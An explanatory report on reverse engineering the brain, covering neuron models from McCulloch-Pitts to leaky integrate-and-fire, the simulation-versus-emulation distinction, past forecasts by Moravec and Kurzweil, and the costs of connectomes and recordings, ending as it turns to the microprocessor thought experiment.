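# Reverse engineering the brain: the case for and against computational models of cognition

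## What it means to reverse engineer a brain

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished device functions without its designer's drawings. For the brain, it means finding out what information nervous tissue takes in, how the tissue processes it and which physical parts do the processing, then expressing the answer as a computer model. Neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists have pursued the idea since at least the 1940s. Supporters want to use such models to study how diseases arise or to repeat an experiment many times on the same simulated animal. Critics doubt that a computational description captures what nervous tissue does, and some reject the comparison between brain and computer outright. Even a very accurate model would leave open the question of whether it is conscious when it runs.

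### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues of attempts to model whole brains, gives counts of about 86 billion neurons in a human, 70 million in a mouse, 140,000 in a fruit fly and 300 in the worm *C. elegans*. A typical neuron has a tree of fine branches called dendrites that collect input, a cell body, and a long output fibre called the axon. Input from other cells raises or lowers the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and runs along the axon. A neuron's spikes all have roughly the same shape, so the information they carry must lie in whether and when they occur.

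In the 1920s the English physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded spikes from a single sensory nerve fibre and found that their frequency increased with the intensity of the stimulus (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Neuroscientists call a rule like this, by which neural activity stands for something in the world, a neural code.

A spike ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, mostly by releasing a chemical. An excitatory synapse moves the receiving cell's voltage towards the threshold, and an inhibitory one moves it away. Some neurons also connect through gap junctions, which pass current directly from cell to cell. A neuron in a mammal's brain forms between 8,000 and 30,000 synapses. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

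A connectome is not a full circuit diagram, for two further reasons. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Signalling chemicals throughout the brain also change how neurons and synapses behave without changing the wiring, a process called neuromodulation. Spikes take milliseconds while the brain's physical structure changes over decades, a range of at least twelve orders of magnitude by the report's count. No model covers all of this, so every modeller has to choose what to leave out.

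### Nervous activity as logic

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts were the first to express mathematically the idea that nervous activity is a form of computation. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) starts from the fact that a neuron at any instant either fires or does not. A statement in logic is likewise either true or false, so one can treat "this neuron is firing now" as a statement and study a network of neurons as a network of statements.

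McCulloch and Pitts made five simplifying assumptions: a neuron fires completely or not at all; a fixed number of its synapses must be active together to make it fire; the only significant delay is at the synapse; one active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing; and the wiring never changes.

Suppose a neuron C needs two active excitatory synapses to fire, and neurons A and B each form one such synapse on it. If only one of them fires, C has one active synapse and does not fire. If both fire at step 1, C fires at step 2. C therefore fires exactly when the statement "A and B both fired one step ago" is true, which makes it an AND gate. If A and B instead form two excitatory synapses each, either one is enough to make C fire, and C computes OR. If A forms two excitatory synapses and B one inhibitory synapse, C computes "A and not B".

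McCulloch and Pitts joined pieces like these into a small net that reproduces an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while one that stays there feels only cold. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at each of the last two steps. If ice touches the skin at step 1 only, "heat" fires at step 4 and "cold" never fires. If the ice stays there, "cold" fires from step 3. The same rule implies that removing the ice always produces a pulse of "heat" three steps after the last contact, however long the ice was there. The model is already useful because it makes a prediction that experiments can test.

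They then proved that this logic can describe every net without loops, and that every expression of the right form describes some net. To have the right form, an expression must be false when all its parts are false, because a neuron with no input does not fire. A net with a tape for storage and some means of reading and writing on it can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised general-purpose computer.

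McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning alters real nets, and dealt with it by substituting a fictitious net with fixed wiring that behaves identically. They wrote that neither of them took this formal equivalence for "a factual explanation", so they were not claiming that brains are logic circuits. They also pointed out that behaviour does not reveal the wiring, because an indefinite number of different nets can realise the same expression, whereas "of imaginable nets, only one in fact exists". Anyone who infers a mechanism from behaviour alone still has this problem, despite eighty years of better equipment.

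### Marr's levels of analysis

If many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, it helps to separate what a system does from how it does it. The vision scientist David Marr gave the standard version of this distinction in *Vision* (1982) and explained it with a supermarket cash register.

The top level covers what the register computes and why. The register adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring its cost back to zero. Together these conditions define addition, so a device that satisfies them has to add. Marr called this kind of argument a computational theory.

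The next question is how the register adds. It needs a representation for numbers, such as decimal digits, and an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine. The choice of representation affects which properties of a number are easy to see. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary notation reverses this.

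The remaining question is what physical parts carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the transistors in a cash register, and Marr mentions a working tic-tac-toe computer that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

These levels of analysis are only loosely coupled, so a question about one of them needs an answer at that level. The afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb has a physical explanation, but a physical explanation is not enough for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation must be a neural circuit with two stable states, but few people would be satisfied by an account that didn't mention that the drawing has two equally good three-dimensional interpretations. Marr's own research with Tomaso Poggio also shows this separation between levels.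 They proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes to recover depth. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it, so they replaced it with a second algorithm but kept the same computational theory.

Marr thought the top level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". Feathers make sense only once we understand aerodynamics. The comparison is persuasive, but his cash register example is an easy case because everybody already knows what a cash register is for. Nobody has a specification for a patch of cortex, the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain, and a researcher who guesses its purpose wrongly may build a good theory of something the tissue does not do.

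### Kinds of model, from coarse to fine

Models of the brain differ in which of Marr's questions they address and in how much biology they contain. The main kinds, with the coarsest at the top, are these:

| Kind of model | Basic unit | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a task | A mental step or quantity, such as an item in memory | Choices, errors and reaction times of a whole person or animal | Neurons |
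| Network of rate units | A unit whose output is one number, standing for how fast a neuron or group of neurons fires | Graded activity and the strengths of connections | Single spikes and their timing |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire model | A neuron as a single point with one voltage | The timing of spikes, the leak of charge, the threshold | The cell's shape and nearly all its ion channels |
| Compartmental model | A segment of a neuron, with its own voltage and ion channels | The branching shape of the cell and the currents inside it | Most of the chemistry |
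| Molecular model | Concentrations of molecules, or single molecules | Chemical reactions at and around the synapse | Scale: such models usually cover a small part of one cell |

Ion channels are pores in the membrane that let charged atoms through, producing the voltage changes that everything else depends on. Most artificial neural networks, including those behind current AI systems, consist of units much like the rate units in the second row.

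The leaky integrate-and-fire model is the workhorse of whole-brain modelling and the one piece of mathematics that a reader needs. Naud and Gerstner trace it to work by Louis Lapicque in 1907. It treats the cell membrane as an electrical component that stores charge and slowly leaks it:

τ du/dt = −(u − E) + R I

Here u is the voltage now, E is the voltage at rest, I is the input current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the effect of an input fades, and is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron according to *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*. The term −(u − E) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to rest more strongly the further away it is. The term R I is the push from the input. A separate rule produces the spikes: when u reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage to a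 lower value. The equation does not describe the shape of the spike.

For a constant current that starts when the cell is at rest, the solution is u = E + R I (1 − e^(−t/τ)), which rises quickly and then flattens out. Suppose the resting voltage is −65 millivolts, the threshold is −50, the voltage resets to −65, τ is 10 milliseconds and R is 10 megaohms. A current of 2 nanoamperes gives R I = 20 millivolts, so the voltage rises toward −45. It reaches about −57 after 5 milliseconds and about −52 after 10. It crosses the threshold after rising 15 of those 20 millivolts, which takes 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 milliseconds. The cell then resets and repeats the cycle, firing about 72 times a second.

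With 3 nanoamperes the climb takes 6.9 milliseconds and the rate is about 144 spikes a second, so 50 percent more current doubles the rate. With 1 nanoampere the voltage settles at −55 millivolts and the cell never fires. Real neurons need a moment to recover after each spike. Adding a dead time of 4 milliseconds, the example used in an NYU course handout, lowers the two firing rates to about 56 and 91 spikes a second, so the extra current no longer doubles the rate.

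The leak also makes timing matter. Suppose two brief inputs each raise the voltage by 8 millivolts, and the cell needs 15 to fire. If they arrive together, they raise it by 16 and the cell fires. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the first has decayed to about 3 by the time the second comes, and the cell does not fire. For the cell to fire, the inputs must arrive within about 1.3 milliseconds of each other. This is the AND gate of McCulloch and Pitts again, with a time window set by the physics of the membrane.

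The model reduces the whole branching cell to a point, so people also call it a point neuron. *Neuronal Dynamics* lists among the model's limitations adaptation (a real neuron often slows down under steady input), bursting (it may fire in rapid clusters) and shunting inhibition (an inhibitory synapse can open a leak that cancels other inputs, whereas the model only subtracts inhibition from them). A compartmental model can include all of these. It splits the cell into segments, each with a similar balance of currents plus extra terms for the ion channels, and lets current flow between neighbours.

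Every channel or branch added to a neuron model brings parameters that someone has to measure or guess. A coarse model with well-measured parameters can therefore outperform a detailed one whose parameters are mostly guesses. How much detail a given question needs has to be worked out case by case.

### Simulation and emulation

How detailed a model is and how closely its output matches a brain's are separate questions. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

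The report's example is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A diary contains far less information than it would take to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different internal states fit the same text. McCulloch and Pitts made the same point about nets and behaviour. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, extends the example to language models in general, which he calls "widely successful brain simulation models".

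Not everyone uses the words this way. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes a whole-brain emulation as "a mechanistic simulation at the scale of the whole brain", which makes emulation one kind of simulation. The report's usage is more convenient because it keeps emulation and simulation separate.

Since "a chosen level of detail" could excuse almost anything, Zanichelli, Schons and their co-authors also set a floor. A minimal brain emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues summarise it on the survey's website, has to meet five conditions:

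- It covers approximately all the neurons in the brain.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of single synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It includes a diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, such as leaky integrate-and-fire units.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes.

The threshold for calling a model "whole brain" has risen. The November 2025 text required at least 90 percent of the neurons. The current version, on the website the team launched in January 2026, requires 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The launch announcement, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, applies the same figures to recordings of brain activity.

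These minimum conditions include neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, so a model that could not learn and had no equivalent of dopamine would still qualify. Meeting the conditions also does not make a model accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative question of how well a model's predictions match the animal. Schons requires much more of what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, adding compartmental neurons, non-neural cells, growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. In October 2025 he wrote that no existing model should count as fully accurate.

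In practice the boundary is gradual. The November text scores models on seven separate dimensions, including the accuracy of the connections and the resolution in time, and a model can score high on one and low on another. For example, it may reproduce an animal's actual wiring but greatly simplify every cell.

### Three tests

The word "emulation" describes what a modeller has put into a model, but the model's quality depends on its output. The rest of this report applies three tests of that output to every case.

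One test of a model is whether it predicts recordings that were not used to fit it. The test is harder when the new recordings differ more from the old ones. The diary model would pass easily if every question resembled an old entry. The recordings also have limits. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but usually from hundreds or a few thousand cells at a time. Calcium imaging, which records a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron is active, can follow up to a million cells in a mouse, but too slowly to resolve single spikes.

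A model can also be tested on whether it predicts the effects of perturbations, which are experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off instead of only recording them. The usual tool is optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light so that experimenters can activate or silence them. Marr's cash register shows why this is a harder test. A rival model that is only a long list of remembered sums would predict every ordinary receipt. But if the register's carrying mechanism breaks, the machine adds 27 and 15 and prints 32, because it drops the 1 carried from 7 + 5. A model with the right algorithm, broken in the same place, also gives 32, while the list still gives 42. Like ordinary receipts, recordings from an undisturbed brain can fit both a right model and a wrong one, and the launch announcement concedes that it is hard to fix a model's parameters from passive recordings alone. The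 problem is worse in brains because of degeneracy, which means that different combinations of parts or settings can produce the same behaviour.

Explaining how the system works means answering Marr's questions: what problem the tissue solves, by what procedure, and in which parts. Under the criteria in the launch announcement, a model must predict neural activity, produce behaviour in a body and respond correctly to controlled perturbations. A model could do all of that without its builders understanding how it works. Even an exact copy of a brain would still need explaining, although researchers would have the considerable advantage of being able to stop it, rewind it and look inside.

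## The forecast that a whole human brain can be modelled

Nobody has a faithful model of a whole human brain, but several authors have tried to forecast when one will exist. Their argument has four steps. First, a brain is a physical object of finite size, so a finite amount of computing must be enough to reproduce what it does. Second, computers keep getting cheaper, so one can estimate when that amount will become affordable. Third, brain scanners keep improving, so researchers will be able to see how the parts work. Fourth, the design to be recovered is smaller than it looks, because the brain grows from a genome that contains less information than many computer programs. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis rejects the first step because he holds that the brain is not computable. Most critics accept that step and dispute the others.

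### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the thin layer of cells at the back of the eye, whose job engineers had already learned to imitate. The retina sends signals to the rest of the brain through about a million fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so doing the retina's job takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions a second. Moravec took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second, or 10^14.

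Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is weak because nobody has measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

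The choice of what to scale by matters more. Moravec scaled by volume. By his figures, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would have given a trillion instructions a second, a hundredth of his estimate. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he got 10 trillion in an earlier calculation that did scale by neuron count.

Moravec also admitted that his total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. He meant it for efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. The total is therefore an estimate for a simulation, not an emulation, and it assumes that the programmer knows what each group of neurons does. Programmers had a fair idea of this for the retina, but they have none for most of the brain.

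His price forecast was good. He expected computers of this power to become cheap in the 2020s, and thought humanlike robots would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

### Understanding the brain region by region

A fast computer would also need software to model the brain, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, proposed to get it by reverse engineering the brain one region at a time. By his count, researchers already had impressive models of a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions. One was Lloyd Watts's model of part of the auditory system, which used five parallel paths to locate and identify sounds in real time.

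Kurzweil argued that a brain region is often simpler to describe than the neurons inside it. Modelling a single transistor requires the physics of semiconductors, whereas a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers can be described with a few formulas. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times, so researchers would have to work it out only once. He estimated that a functional model of the whole brain would need 10^16 calculations a second, and that reproducing what happens in every dendrite and synapse would need a thousand times more. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he applied the idea to the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. He proposed that it consists of about 300 million copies of one pattern-recognising module, each with about 100 neurons. Lower modules recognise the strokes of a letter,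 and higher ones recognise letters, words and eventually ideas.

The multiplying circuit is an easy case, like Marr's cash register, because everyone knows what it is for and can therefore ignore the transistors. Nobody can yet tell which details of a patch of cortex to ignore. Kurzweil himself called the cortex the least understood part of the brain.

He expected better scanners to fill the gap. He claimed that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year, and predicted that in the 2020s billions of microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would record a living brain from inside. No such robots exist. The bandwidth of neural recording grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, but doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 130,000.

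### Whether the genome limits the design

Kurzweil thought the brain's design was manageable because the human genome is small. It holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repeated sequences, and he estimated that it would compress to 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the program for Microsoft Word. Elsewhere he gave figures of 50 million bytes, quoted in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), and 23 million, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*.

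Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the targets of the brain's 100 trillion synapses takes about 450 terabytes, more than half a million times the size of the uncompressed genome. Moravec had similarly argued that an insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, is large enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, while the human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. Kurzweil and Moravec both concluded that the human genome specifies a process that builds the brain. In Kurzweil's version, the wiring starts out largely random and then organises itself.

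The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked this argument on his blog in August 2010, after press reports of a talk by Kurzweil. Genes encode proteins and the conditions under which cells make them. A brain forms as billions of cells divide, move and signal to one another, and the effect of a gene depends on which cells are nearby and what has already happened to them. The genome produces a brain only within a living embryo, so reading it does not reveal the brain's design in the way that reading a program's code reveals what the program does.

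Kurzweil answered that the press had misreported him and that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. The two men agreed that, as Skepticblog puts it, "you have to examine the brain to reverse engineer the brain." They disagreed about whether the genome limits how complex the brain's design can be.

Kurzweil is right in a narrow sense. A short rule can produce a long result, and a description of the result never has to be longer than the rule plus a description of the machine that runs it. But for the brain, that machine is the chemistry of the egg and its surroundings, and nobody knows how long a description of that would be. A small design can also be very hard to work out from what it produces. A cipher program of a few hundred lines can scramble a message so well that no one can recover the key from the output. This limit on length also applies only to a brain that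 has learned nothing. Kurzweil himself estimates that interaction with the world makes a brain about a billion times more complex than its genome, so a model of an adult brain has to get that information from adults.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded the Allen Institute for Brain Science, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a broader objection in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They disputed Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technical progress is speeding up so much that the 21st century will see 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. They argued that understanding does not accelerate in this way. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that the brain is "getting harder as we learn more", because every closer look reveals more variation among neurons. They called this the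 complexity brake. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* reproduces a passage in which they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where "every structure has been precisely shaped by millions of years of evolution".

According to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that working out all the interactions among the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex would take about 10 million years, even if the work kept speeding up at the pace of computer chips. Koch did not think the task hopeless, because engineers can study the modules of an electronic circuit separately, and the brain may have modules too. That would help only if the modules interact weakly enough that findings about one still hold when the others are running.

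Within days, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. His main argument was again about the genome. If evolution had shaped every circuit separately, the design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, more than the genome can hold, so he concluded that most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns.

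That reply refutes the literal claim that every circuit has its own inherited design. It does not show that researchers can recover the patterns quickly, and the record supports Allen and Greaves on speed. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, seventeen years after 2008 researchers still did not know which biological details a faithful model needs. Candidates include gap junctions, specific proteins, neuromodulators and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

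### Copying a brain without understanding it

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, had already described a way to model a brain without knowing what each region is for. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), they proposed to preserve a brain, slice it, scan the slices, use software to convert the images into a network of model neurons, and run the network. Modellers would still need to know how each type of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs.

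The computing power needed depends on how detailed the copy has to be, so Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap set out levels of detail from whole brain regions down to single molecules. They estimated about 10^18 operations a second for a network of spiking neurons and about 10^22 for one that also tracks the electrical state of each segment of each cell. They thought that if the more detailed of these two models was enough, a human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

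Allen and Greaves also objected to copying, using a variant of Marr's remark about feathers that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes. They argued that even a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how it flies. Kurzweil similarly wrote that one could in theory copy a brain without understanding its overall plan, but that this was unlikely to work in practice because one must understand the plan to know which details are essential.

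Supporters of emulation now propose to settle this by experiment. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, then find out which details a model can omit. The strategy is sensible, though adopting it means accepting that nobody can yet specify what a human scan would have to record.

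### What a map of the human brain would cost

The connectome is the part of the project with the clearest cost. Technicians cut preserved tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the original worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent larval zebrafish projects have cost about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold in just under four decades, halving about every five years.

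Mapping a human connectome would require a much larger fall in the cost per neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calculates that to stay within a budget of one billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Getting from $100 to one cent at the historical pace would take nearly 70 years. Mammalian neurons also cost more to map at the outset, because they are larger and have more branches. Proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, a year's work for about 1.4 million people.

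Forecasts of a cheap connectome therefore depend on automating this work. Google's PATHFINDER, a tracing program trained on thousands of correct reconstructions to recognise realistic neuron shapes, cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, which would still leave some 17,000 years of labour for one mouse. The non-profit organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which coloured antibodies make visible. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, could replace the electron microscopes. If proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars and the first human one about $100 billion.

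The images also have to be stored. Each pixel represents a cube of tissue about 10 nanometres on a side, so a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 of them and takes up a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) at one byte each. A mouse brain of around 500 cubic millimetres would take up 500 petabytes, the same figure that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, reached in 2023. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives a higher figure for a mouse, about an exabyte (1,000 petabytes), and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 million petabytes) for a human.

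### The shortage of recordings

A connectome comes from dead tissue, but a modeller also needs to know how the neurons behaved when alive. Schons sets a target of 200 samples per neuron per second, which means 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Today's best optical recordings follow a million cells at about 20 samples a second, or 20 million measurements a second. That is short of the target by a factor of 700 for the mouse and 860,000 for the human. At the rate of improvement since 2008, the human gap would take about 50 years to close. That estimate is optimistic because the method needs genetically modified neurons and surgery to expose them, and light does not reach deep into a large brain.

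No experiment has captured single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal, including the worm. Schons therefore expects that researchers will have to infer activity in larger brains from structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative. To develop this approach, they need recordings and a wiring diagram from the same animal. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish as it performed tasks, and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading was still under way when Schons wrote in 2026.

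### One estimate of the computing

Modellers no longer need the retina to estimate the computing, because they can measure what existing models use. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron in a mouse model. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives:

- 86 billion × 0.3 million = 2.6 × 10^16 operations a second at the low end, and 86 billion × 4 million = 3.4 × 10^17 at the high end
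- 86 billion × 15 kilobytes = 1.3 petabytes of memory at the low end, and 86 billion × 30 kilobytes = 2.6 petabytes at the high end

Set beside the older figures, the result falls in the middle of a very wide range:

| Estimate | What the model reproduces | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | The combined effect of groups of about 1,000 neurons | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The function of each region | 10^16 |
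| Mouse figures scaled up | Every neuron, in simplified form | 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Every neuron as a spiking unit | 10^18 |
| Schons, 2026 | Every neuron, in the simplest form | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | The electrical state of each segment of each neuron | 10^22 |

The scaled-up mouse figure is a lower bound. It assumes that a human neuron is no more demanding to simulate than a mouse neuron. It covers simplified cells, with no growth of new connections and little or no neuromodulation. A neuron with 8,000 synapses needs about 36 kilobytes just to list their targets at 36 bits each, which exceeds the memory allowance unless the software compresses the list. The figure also includes only arithmetic, while large simulations spend most of their time moving data between chips. Schons estimates that a human-scale run would take 20,000 graphics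 processors and would still be slowed by this traffic. The same problem slowed a simplified network of 86 billion neurons, which a team at Fudan University ran at 1/120 of real speed.

Even so, a large data centre could supply computing on this scale, and hardware has been sufficient for small brains for decades. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, and the worm *C. elegans* has about 300. Yet nobody has a good model of the worm. Modellers lack the data to set the parameters, and a faster computer would not fix a badly fitted model. At 10,000 parameters per neuron, a model of a human brain would have nearly 10^15 parameters, and modellers would have to measure or infer each one.

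### Old predictions and current dates

Kurzweil attached dates to his forecasts in 2005, so one can now check most of them.

| Kurzweil's forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers with enough power to emulate human intelligence (10^16 calculations a second) | 2010 | Japan's K computer reached this speed in 2011 |
| The same power in a device the size of a personal computer | 2020 | Missed: the RTX 4090 of 2022 has less than a hundredth of it |
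| A detailed understanding of how all the brain's regions work | 2025 | Missed |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Capable AI exists, but it does not model the brain |
| Computers pass the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person by conversation | 2029 | Met early, at least for short conversations |

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5. When the model had instructions to adopt a persona, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time.

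Kurzweil was therefore nearly right about when capable AI would arrive, but he wrongly expected its software to come from reverse engineering the brain. Language models instead learn from text through backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to its share of the error. In 2005 Kurzweil had dismissed backpropagation as an account of how real synapses learn. "They don't use the same architecture as a human brain does", Schons told the Allen Institute in May 2026.

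Allen and Greaves did not foresee this either. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that the software for human-level AI could come from a scientific understanding of the brain, from a duplicate of a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch, and that none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. Progress has come from the third approach. This does not bear on their doubts about neuroscience, but it removes one of the main motives for modelling the brain. Schons began his research hoping that brain models would make AI safer, but he has become less sure of this because AI has developed so fast. He now stresses the models' value for studying the brain and its diseases.

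Current forecasts are more cautious than Kurzweil's. The Allen Institute calls human brain emulation "likely a few decades away" and expects emulations of the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly in three to eight years. It says a human emulation would occupy roughly an entire data centre, and that researchers would still have to infer what some neurons do. Schons suggests a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. The two forecasts are not independent, because Schons led the 2025 survey and its co-author Anton Arkhipov works at the Allen Institute.

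The human budget is also hard to reconcile with Schons's own figure of about $100 billion for the first human connectome, unless microscopes and storage become much cheaper. He allows for costs ten times higher and a delay of 20 to 50 years, which stretches the forecast to the end of the century. AI could shorten the timeline, but he doubts that it will speed up every stage, because preparing and imaging tissue takes as long as the chemistry and physics require. Progress also depends on how many people work on the problem, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are directly engaged in it.

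The first human model would probably be a generic brain without any particular person's memories. Schons expects modellers to combine measurements from many individuals, since no single brain will yield enough data.

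## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

Researchers who plan to model the brain assume that collecting enough data and analysing it well will show them how the brain works. They cannot check this assumption on a brain, because nobody knows how the brain works. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that the problem is circular, because researchers need data to test their analysis methods but need tested methods to tell whether the data will be useful. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. The methods produced results that looked much like findings about brains but explained very little about the microprocessor.

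### Lazebnik's radio

The idea came from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), by the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers in the field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, and it seemed to him that the more facts they gathered, the less they understood. A school mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's old transistor radio, which had about a hundred components.

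His biologists buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which the field names the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which part a radio needs. The two parts are presumably antennas for different wavebands, but nobody gets the idea of a waveband from removing parts.

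These biologists could replace a visibly burnt-out part but could not repair a radio whose adjustable parts were set wrongly, because a setting doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. A repairman could, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the key value of each component, so an engineer can recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do.

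Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) tells a similar story, in which researchers study a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and conclude that the video card is necessary for video. Both stories were thought experiments, but Jonas and Kording ran a real experiment on a microprocessor.

### The chip as a laboratory animal

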